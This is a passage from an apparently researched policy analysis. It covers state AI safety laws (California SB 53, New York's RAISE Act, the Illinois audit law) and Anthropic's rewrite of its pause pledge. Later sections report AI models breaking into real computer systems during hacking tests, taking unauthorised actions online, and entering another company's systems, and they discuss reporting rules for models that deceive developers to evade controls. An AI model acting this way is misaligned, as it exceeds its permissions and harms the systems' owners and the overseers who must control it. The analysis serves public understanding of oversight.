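Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). That was two months before the working group published its draft, but he later used the group's report to shape and defend the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a staff analysis written two days before the final Senate vote, linked the bill's rules on disclosure, incidents and whistleblowers to passages in the report.

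The same analysis contains the best direct evidence of accommodation in any of the cases so far. It lists changes that legislators had recently made "to address opposition concerns", including these:

- They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
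- They took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered, leaving another department to make recommendations.
- They limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.
- They ended whistleblower protection for contractors.

The working group's report cannot explain most of these cuts. The group had wanted independent evaluation, so removing the audits went against its advice. A higher revenue threshold also relied more on the kind of measure the group had warned about. Contractors matter because they include outside testers, who may discover a danger that the developer would prefer to keep quiet.

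The list comes close to the conclusive evidence described earlier. Committee staff wrote it for legislators who knew the bill's history, and had little reason to credit the opponents falsely. But it does not show which opponent wanted each change, or whether Wiener proposed the cuts himself or accepted them to keep his colleagues' votes.

### Did the opponents stop fighting?

Most of the registered opponents continued to object. The Chamber of Progress, which had fought SB 1047, also opposed SB 53, as did the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and two national technology associations. CalChamber and two other trade groups thanked Wiener for his improvements but said they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it further. The committee's staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest changes.

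CalChamber and its allies now wanted 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty, better protection for trade secrets and no special whistleblower rules for AI. They also complained that the revenue threshold exempted small developers of dangerous models, and cited the working group in support. Their point was good, but their sincerity is harder to judge, because covering small firms would have strengthened the bill's text while also giving start-ups a reason to join the campaign against it.

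The clearest gain from softening the bill was the support of Anthropic, a large developer. In its letter to the committee, the company praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Although the trade associations remained dissatisfied, Anthropic's support may have made it easier for Newsom to sign, since he could no longer expect every affected company to object.

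The election fund Leading the Future launched shortly before the September amendments, so California is the first case so far whose outcome it could have influenced. But the committee did not list it as an opponent, and trade associations were already asking for similar concessions before it launched. Their ordinary lobbying is enough to explain the cuts.

### Who gave way to whom

In his statement for the committee, Wiener said SB 53 would keep California in the lead and show that "safety does not stifle success". He did not present the bill as a concession, but his statement, like other official statements of motive, is weak evidence of his reasons.

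Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. The Senate had passed SB 1047 by more than that, but the Assembly had passed it with 48 votes, six short of two-thirds. Wiener therefore needed either more votes in the Assembly or a bill that Newsom would sign.

Newsom's signature also suggests that he vetoed SB 1047 mainly because of the burden it put on developers. SB 53 keeps two features he had criticized. It singles out the largest models, using the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and a new revenue test that narrows the strictest duties further, and it does not distinguish between risky and basic uses of a model. A poor threshold arguably does less damage when the duties are light, and state officials must now recommend updates to it every year. But if those features had been his main reasons for the veto, he should have vetoed SB 53 too.

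The veto was imposed on Wiener, and he responded with strategic accommodation. He gave up the ban on unreasonable risk, the shutdown rule and eventually the audits, but kept legal duties that the state could enforce. In 2024 he was mainly accommodating the governor, whose reasons may have been economic or the result of lobbying. By September 2025 the organised opposition was winning concessions directly.

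Without the opposition, SB 53 would probably have kept the audits and the larger penalties. It is much less certain that Newsom would have signed SB 1047, because he could have worried about driving companies away even if none had lobbied him. Learning also contributed to the change, since the working group made a serious argument for putting disclosure first. But the group's report explains why the law requires publication better than why it requires so little else.

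### Did SB 53 give up what mattered?

The case against SB 53 is that a developer can comply with it and still release a dangerous model. The committee's staff called it "very light-touch" and noted that it sets no particular standards for developers' safety practices. A company with $500 million in revenue would pay at most $1 million, or 0.2% of its revenue, for a violation. For a model with $1 billion in computing costs, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to the public.

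A developer can also weaken its framework without anyone's consent, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If a competitor gets ahead, the developer may prefer some bad publicity to keeping an expensive promise.

The case for SB 53 is that its duties are clear enough to enforce. A court can easily establish whether a company published a document or missed a 15-day deadline. Under SB 1047, a court might have had to decide whether a developer took reasonable care with a kind of model nobody had built before, when experts disagreed about the tests. Most of SB 1047's financial penalties also depended on harm or an imminent threat, although the attorney general could have sought a court order earlier. SB 53 lets the state penalise a company for breaking its commitments before anyone is harmed.

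Anthropic also argued that a law would let companies compete while remaining transparent, whereas they might otherwise face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. It admitted that SB 53 would mostly "formalize practices" that it and other leading developers already followed. That makes its endorsement less impressive, because the law required little new work from Anthropic and might require more from rivals that disclosed less. But the argument is still reasonable, since a promise that is easy to keep today may become harder to keep when a company wants to release something riskier.

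SB 1047's sponsors seem to have accepted the bargain. After the veto, Economic Security California Action called SB 1047 the country's "most promising opportunity" to put guardrails on AI in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). A year later it sponsored SB 53, as did the youth organisation Encode, another SB 1047 sponsor. They may have thought the new bill was a useful first step, or the only one Newsom would sign.

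SB 53 is probably better compared with no law at all, which is what California had after the veto, and by that standard it was a gain. The audits, which were not due until 2030, would have made it a larger gain by addressing the law's main weakness, its reliance on companies' descriptions of themselves. California legislators returned to auditing in separate bills in 2026.

### The first year

When Newsom signed SB 53, the California Governor's Office said in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law would both "boost innovation and protect public safety". Newsom also called it a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

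Developers' filings from the first year are weak evidence that SB 53 changed their behaviour. The law requires developers to publish a report on each model, but they can meet this duty with a "system card", a document that leading companies already released with new models. Stronger evidence would be a company disclosing a risk it had previously kept private, or keeping a promise that had become inconvenient.

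Large developers must regularly send California's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries are confidential, partly to protect trade secrets and security. The office must publish anonymised summaries of the incidents reported to it, but the first is not due until January 2027, when the attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is also due.

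SB 53's definition of an incident may not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents entered another company's systems during a test without hurting anyone. Three of the law's four categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, which it defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

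SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that the break-in met that test, but not on the grounds that no one was injured. SB 53's definition is narrower, partly because of the September concessions. As a result, the state may receive fewer reports of the near misses that the working group had hoped legislators would learn from.

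## New York's RAISE Act and the new audit laws

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with a ban on unreasonably risky releases much like the one in SB 1047. The amended version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 omitted the ban, and much of its text matched SB 53. But in July 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring the independent audits that legislators in California and New York had removed from their bills, and in September California set up a system for approving auditors.

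### The RAISE Act in three versions

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March, required annual audits and protected whistleblowers, including contractors and unpaid advisers. The revised version that legislators passed in June, before the bill reached Hochul, omitted both provisions. Hochul's changes are in a later bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which repeals and replaces the June text.

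| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Final text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Same | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Release at unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned | Not banned |
| Independent audit | Every year | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | 5% of computing costs, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
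| Court orders to stop a violation | Available | Available | Not provided |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Who receives them | Attorney general | Attorney general and the homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

For a developer that had spent $1 billion on training, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million and then to $1 million. The June text's definition of an incident, like SB 1047's, covered some cases of a model acting without a user's request, even if nobody was hurt. The final text uses California's narrower list.

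New York's final law still differs from SB 53. Developers have 72 hours to report most incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The June bill had left enforcement to the attorney general, but the final law creates a specialised office inside the state's bank and insurance regulator. The office can write rules, consider further reporting requirements and charge large developers for its costs. Legislators lost the ban, but the office is closer to a regulator than anything in the June bill. If it hires good staff, it may notice problems that a general prosecutor would miss, but it cannot block a release.

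### Who asked for the changes

Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reported that Hochul asked for changes to scale back the RAISE Act after companies had lobbied against it. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributed the changes to industry pressure, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails.

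Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole bill with California's law or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, then negotiated a compromise. New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it afterwards, and Hochul did so on 19 December 2025. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

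Hochul gave a different reason in her approval message. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote her objection that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". This is a fair criticism of the ban on "unreasonable" risk, which was as vague as SB 1047's. But it does not explain the smaller penalties, because lowering a fine makes a duty cheaper to break without making it more specific.

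Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* suggested that closer alignment with California could also make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. Hochul controlled only New York's law, so she could not align the two by strengthening California's. She also accepted a shorter reporting deadline and a new office, so uniformity cannot have been her only aim.

The federal government also applied pressure. Alston & Bird, a law firm, noted that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act eight days after Trump issued an executive order to challenge burdensome state AI laws. The order may have made it seem safer to use a text that another large state had already adopted. But if Hochul's main aim had been to please Trump, she would have vetoed the bill.

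Industry lobbying is therefore the best-supported explanation for the December cuts, although the evidence comes from journalists' accounts rather than private papers. Hochul's threat forced Bores to choose between a weaker law and none, and he accepted the weaker one, much as Wiener had accommodated Newsom. Leading the Future still campaigned against Bores in the June primary despite the compromise.

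### Registration without permission

From 1 January 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with the new office. This requirement registers companies, not individual models. Registration was the weaker of the two options Altman put to the Senate in 2023.

The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It does not have to describe what a model can do, and the act does not let the office reject a developer as unsafe. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any fees it owes. The main benefit is that officials will know whom to call after an incident and the public will be able to see which companies have filed.

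Illinois begins a similar register on the same day. From January 2028, New York's office must also publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents and any changes it recommends to the law.

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed quickly and with support from both parties. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed her first amendment to the bill on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), which also lists Republican co-sponsors in both chambers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) quotes his hope that Illinois would be a "national leader in setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth".

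Most of the act follows the template that California and New York share, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) pointed out. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identified the annual audit as a significant step beyond the other two states. From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out this procedure for large developers:

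1. The developer chooses and pays an auditor that has worked with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings.
2. The developer gives the auditor the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. It may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking.
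3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks and public disclosures, explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

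The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, which govern how to conduct an audit but not how safe a model has to be. For the safety standard, the auditor relies largely on the developer's own framework. Akerman, another law firm, loosely compared the act to securities law, under which companies must disclose information and investors make their own judgments, since Illinois does not decide which models are good or bad.

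Suppose a company promises in its framework to test each new model for help with biological weapons and to delay release until its safeguards meet a stated level. An auditor with access to the original results could discover that managers released a model before its safeguards had passed, which a reader of the company's published summary probably could not. But if the company had promised only to "consider" the results, the auditor might find that the same release complied.

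A bad audit report gives the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit, because a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law. The report does not stop a release or bring an automatic fine. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that skips the audit faces the same penalties.

The audit has two significant gaps. It covers how a developer plans to identify and respond to incidents, but not the developer's separate legal duty to report them to the state. The act also entitles officials only to a redacted report, whereas the March 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have let New York's attorney general read the full one.

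Otherwise the Illinois audit closely resembles the one New York dropped, including the 90-day grace period for newly covered developers and the assessment of senior staff's authority. Illinois added the rules on auditors' competence, financial interests and fees. It also protected the audit against weaker federal rules by letting developers comply through a federal law instead only if that law requires comparable audits. New York's equivalent clause covers only incident reports. Neither clause would help if Congress overrode state laws on frontier safety, as OpenAI has proposed.

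### California approves auditors but requires no audits

California's SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, was originally more ambitious and more generous to developers. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that early drafts would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

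Later drafts dropped certification and the presumption, and would have created a state commission to develop standards for assessing models. The final version dropped the commission too. Under the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. Applicants propose their own tests and methods, and the agency considers whether they have enough expertise and independence. The agency will also have procedures for suspending organizations that misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest.

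The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It draws on existing standards and does not have to write its own safety standard. Hiring a verification organisation is voluntary, and developers may pay one market rates as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

If someone later sues the developer, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This is better for injured people than the original presumption, which could have let a lax certifier weaken their case, but it gives developers less reason to volunteer for an audit.

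The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) described the bill as setting minimum standards for AI audits under any state statute. The law therefore sets rules for audits that other laws require, but SB 53 no longer requires any. LegiList's *AB 1405* records an earlier draft that also restricted auditors' disclosure of confidential information and barred them from retaliating against whistleblowers.

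The organisation Fathom was the source of SB 813, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). Omidyar Network (2026), which makes grants and investments, supported both bills. At a hearing summarised by Citizen Portal, the Transparency Coalition told legislators that AB 1405 was "a good first step" and that business depends on audited accounts. The California Chamber of Commerce declared its "strong opposition" to the bill as drafted, calling it premature because AI auditing had no objective standards for judging auditors.

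The Chamber had a point, since a place on a state register can make a poor auditor look trustworthy. But a profession usually develops its standards by doing the work, so waiting for mature standards could mean waiting indefinitely. Senators gave SB 813 final approval 37 to 0, and Newsom signed both bills on 9 September.

### What came back in 2026

State legislators dropped several provisions from their AI bills in 2024 and 2025, including bans on unreasonable risk, court orders, audits and large penalties. In 2026 they restored only the audits, and only Illinois made them compulsory. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) called this a move from transparency to verification. The return of audits interrupts the retreat from licensing to disclosure, but the states did not restore the provisions that would have let courts stop a release.

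The Fable 5 order and the break-in at Hugging Face, the most alarming events of 2026, cannot explain the Illinois law, because legislators voted on it in May, before either happened. Those events may have made California's senators more willing to approve SB 813, but it would probably have passed easily anyway because it requires nothing of developers.

The Illinois vote also suggests that fear of the opposition's election money was not holding back legislators in every state. Leading the Future had been raising money for nine months, yet not one member of the Illinois House voted no. An audit gave opponents less to object to than a ban would have. Some developers were also coming to favour outside checks, which Anthropic and OpenAI both included in their 2026 proposals for national law.

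These companies may have learned from the summer's incidents, but they also had commercial reasons to prefer audits. The leading developers already publish frameworks and have staff who can deal with auditors. An audit could expose a competitor that neglects its promises, while leaving each company free to decide when to release its models.

### Auditors whom developers choose and pay

An audit requirement is stronger than a disclosure requirement because someone outside the company can compare its claims with its records. It is also less likely to overwhelm a small state agency than having the agency inspect companies itself. Federal testers now publish so little about particular models that by 2028 the public might learn more about a company's safety practices from a redacted Illinois audit than from anything the federal government releases.

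The main weakness is that developers choose their own auditors. The Illinois rule on fees prevents a company from paying more for a favourable report, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again next year. There are only a few large developers, so losing one as a client could be expensive. Many of the few people qualified to do the work have also worked for the developers or may want to, and the rules on financial interests do not remove those ties.

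Even an honest auditor would mostly check whether a company had kept its promises. A developer with a demanding framework could receive a worse report than one that promised little, which gives developers a reason to promise less. Publishing the frameworks limits this somewhat, because outsiders can compare them and criticise weak ones. Public testers, by contrast, can look for dangers that the developer's framework ignores.

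Illinois had no public inspectors doing this work, so the audits under its new law add to oversight there. The audits would become a poor substitute for public inspection if legislators or courts treated a clean audit as proof that a model was safe, or if Congress used private audits as a reason not to fund public testing.

The states already have some of the means to make auditors more independent. New York will charge large developers for the costs of its new office, and a state could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. California plans to designate qualified organisations but will not require anyone to hire them. Illinois will require developers to hire auditors but has no list of approved ones, so its legislators could require developers to choose from California's list.

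## Anthropic's pause pledge and Open Philanthropy's new name

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to stop developing more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind. Three months earlier, Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety work, had renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Neither change needed a government official's approval. If safety institutions were making concessions to their opponents, those concessions should be easiest to see in private bodies like these, whose leaders could choose what to give up. The federal government could still put pressure on Anthropic, as the Fable 5 order later showed, but it could not rewrite the company's policy.

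### A pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, six weeks before the Bletchley summit. "Scaling" means making models more capable through more computing power or better algorithms. The policy dealt with catastrophes, which Anthropic (2023) defined as devastation directly caused by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company borrowed its method from laboratories that handle dangerous germs, where the rules get stricter as the germs get deadlier. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and listed the safeguards each level required.

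Claude 2, Anthropic's main model at the time, was at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not seem to pose a significant risk of catastrophe. A model could reach ASL-3 either by making a deliberate catastrophe substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did, or by succeeding at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could gather resources and survive without human help.

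Some of the safeguards governed training, because thieves might steal a dangerous model or it might escape during internal use. Others governed release. If tests during training suggested that a model was approaching ASL-3, Anthropic would have to pause training until its security could keep out criminals and make theft expensive even for a hostile government. Before resuming, it would also have to work out how to recognise an ASL-4 model. It could not release the finished model until expert testers had tried and failed to find a risk of catastrophe.

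*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points out that the pledge always had an exception. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless and clearly malicious developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of its danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic used this exception, it would also press the US government to regulate. It made the change three weeks before Trump won the presidential election, so his victory cannot explain it.

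Anthropic narrowed another commitment in May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards. According to its online change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company no longer required its security to stop sophisticated insiders. Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a foreign state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but critics were already complaining of a retreat. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that month was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

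### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own commitments include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, such as software that screens users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic moved some of the most demanding safeguards, such as security against hackers working for powerful states, to its recommendations for the industry.

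It also introduced two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public, nonbinding goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some used only internally, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks.

Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors:

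- It has a significant lead, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has such a lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic would then have to match their precautions before going ahead.

Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, a term the company currently reserves for those that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A model that made biological weapons much easier to build but didn't help much with AI research would trigger neither promise. The promise about a lead may never apply, because the leading companies keep releasing models of similar strength. Anthropic admitted that it would often lack the information to know which situation it was in.

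| | Version 1.0, 2023 | Version 3.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must pause | Whenever its safeguards fall behind its models' abilities | Only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Danger from rivals' models | No excuse for Anthropic's own, except in an emergency | May help to justify going ahead, if the board and a separate trust approve |
| Safeguards for future models | Anthropic defines the tests for each level before training models at the level below | Anthropic recommends a standard of argument to the whole industry |
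| Public account of risks | A "model card" for each significant new model | Model reports, regular Risk Reports and a roadmap |

Anthropic's most fundamental change was in how it treats its rivals' conduct. In 2023 it wrote that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to", because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". By 2026 it thought that one company pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.

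The rewrite was a retreat because Anthropic gave up a binding duty, though one it had imposed on itself and could always have revoked. Williams and Freund noted that the rewrite did not lower any safeguard already in place. California's SB 53 did little to protect the pledge, since it lets developers weaken their own frameworks. Anthropic also meets its legal duties through a separate document, so breaking a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy might not break the law.

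### Why Anthropic gave up the pledge

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed a combination of ambiguous evidence about risk, "an anti-regulatory political climate" and future requirements that would be very hard for one company to meet alone. In 2023 it had hoped that if a model crossed a danger threshold, that would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it turned out to be very hard to tell when a model had crossed one.

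Biological weapons were the clearest example. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial whose results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Governments were unlikely to restrain a whole industry on such ambiguous evidence.

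On the requirements, Anthropic cited a RAND study that found it "currently not possible" to secure a model against the most capable state hackers. Keeping the pledge might therefore have meant pausing for years.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in a personal capacity that the change was "first and foremost" about learning from design flaws (Karnofsky, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). In his view, the old policy had distorted the company's judgement of its own models. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require a pause that could greatly damage the company, so they felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not. Karnofsky had felt this pressure himself, but he did not think staff had made unreasonable decisions.

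This admission is useful evidence because it reflects badly on Anthropic, although it also supports the change Karnofsky wanted. Some of it has independent support. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote in its log that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but said the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked.

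Experience with the policy was therefore a real cause. It explains the Risk Reports particularly well, because a company can be more candid about a danger if admitting it does not force a shutdown. But that experience does not fully explain why Anthropic gave up the pause. The company had learned that its promise might soon become very expensive, which mattered because its rivals would carry on.

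Karnofsky made the same connection. He thought slowing down might be a good idea if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same, but that some companies close behind would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. In a TIME interview that Futurism quoted, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". The AI Now Institute gave a less sympathetic version of this explanation in its headline, *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*.

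Competition is the best-supported reason Anthropic dropped the pause pledge. The lack of a binding law is part of that explanation, because a law holding every leading developer to the same standard would have removed most of the disadvantage of pausing alone. Anthropic had made a similar argument for SB 53 the year before. Its two remaining promises to delay also take competition into account, since they apply only when delaying would not put the company behind its competitors.

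The organised opposition helped create these conditions to the extent that its lobbying kept Congress from acting. But Congress might have done nothing anyway, and Karnofsky wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were already well known by 2026.

### Was Anthropic trying to calm its opponents?

gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026), an anonymous blog post, noted that the new policy came out on the day Dario Amodei faced the head of the Pentagon. The coincidence proves very little. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, and Anthropic had prepared a new policy, a roadmap and a first Risk Report by the time of the meeting. A confrontation that day cannot have produced them.

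Gradual political pressure is harder to rule out. Karnofsky began his campaign a month after Trump's inauguration and a month after joining Anthropic full-time, so the timing fits either explanation. He also worried that burdensome rules with modest benefits would cause a "backlash" against safety policies in general. Of the company's explanations, this comes closest to describing an accommodation to political pressure. He seems to have had in mind a backlash from colleagues who had to carry out the rules as well as from outside critics.

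Anthropic's other actions make it unlikely that it was mainly trying to placate opponents of regulation. In Version 3.0 it wrote that outside bodies should probably decide which leading developers must prove their systems safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. It was also helping to fund candidates who wanted stricter regulation, and in June Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases. A company trying to placate those opponents would have given up these demands before a voluntary policy that bound only itself.

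### Did the pledge ever mean much?

Karnofsky complained that people had come to see the old policy as an unbreakable promise, although he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression. They had good reason to see it that way. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic had called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

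Williams and Freund were unhappy with the rewrite at first but warmed to it. They reasoned that Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. Using the exception would have tempted the company to understate how much danger its own models added. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep.

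Their argument is persuasive only if the pledge had no influence on decisions. A promise can restrain a company because breaking it in public is embarrassing. Williams and Freund acknowledged this drawback. A company that reported an unacceptable danger in a Risk Report but defended a release anyway would cause much less alarm than one that broke a pledge. They also feared that other companies would copy the retreat but not the new reports. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks since 2023.

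They were less convinced by Anthropic's response to the problem it had described. They argued that if nothing except regulation could stop developers from undercutting one another, the company should be doing more to get it. A reader commenting on Karnofsky's post was harsher, accusing both him and Amodei of shirking responsibility for regulation. Amodei's proposal in June partly answered this criticism, but only after the company had given up its own restraint.

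Anthropic continued to revise the policy. In early April, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and announced that it had met two roadmap goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. These steps are much easier than making a model secure, so they were weak evidence that the roadmap was working. Later that month, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern it, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, kept the appendix on competitors.

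The public learned some things from the reports that it would not otherwise have known. In August, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had developed but not released a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

### The pauses of summer 2026

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for the tests, and a mistake in an outside contractor's set-up gave the models internet access. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers had intentionally given it internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described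 both sets of events and the company's response.

Anthropic then revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was the second leading company to disclose such a pause, following OpenAI, which had stopped some training for two weeks after attacks by its own agents. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, tightened its rules for outside testers and planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

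The pause shows that the company could stop without a pledge that required it to. Whether the old policy would have required a pause is debatable, because its requirements depended on a model's tested abilities and the safeguards for them, not on incidents. Karnofsky had predicted in February that no leading company would significantly slow down on its own because of a policy like this one. The pauses do not clearly contradict him, since both companies acted after embarrassing incidents and neither stopped for long. Each also knew that its closest rival was dealing with a similar failure, which reduced the competitive disadvantage of stopping.

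The pause also did not show that Anthropic's internal checks worked well. Greg Casar, the Democrat who co-sponsored the bill to ban superintelligence, complained in a letter to the company that the earliest incident, in April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. His office also published his observation that Anthropic had begun reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar had a political interest in making voluntary safety measures look inadequate, but he took the dates from Anthropic's reply to him.

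In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had since added tests for such misbehaviour, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, which shows whether a model will go outside the permitted targets to solve it.

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. He also called for the industry to coordinate its pace of development and for governments to cooperate. Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

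This commitment addresses a weakness that Williams and Freund had found in Version 3.0, which let Anthropic choose its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to redact. That version required an outside review only if a Risk Report covered a highly capable model and left out important information. Karnofsky had defended the narrow requirement by arguing that few qualified reviewers were free of ties to the company. Evaluators working inside the company could notice a problem as it happened instead of reading about it in a finished report. But finding independent evaluators will be difficult for the same reason, and Amodei's commitment is voluntary, like the pledge Anthropic dropped in February.

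Amodei called for coordination and did not propose a return to a promise to stop alone. His call fits the reason Anthropic had given for the rewrite, and the company again said it wanted a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to the pace of development. Anthropic was more willing to accept limits if its rivals accepted them too, as the competition explanation predicts.

### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

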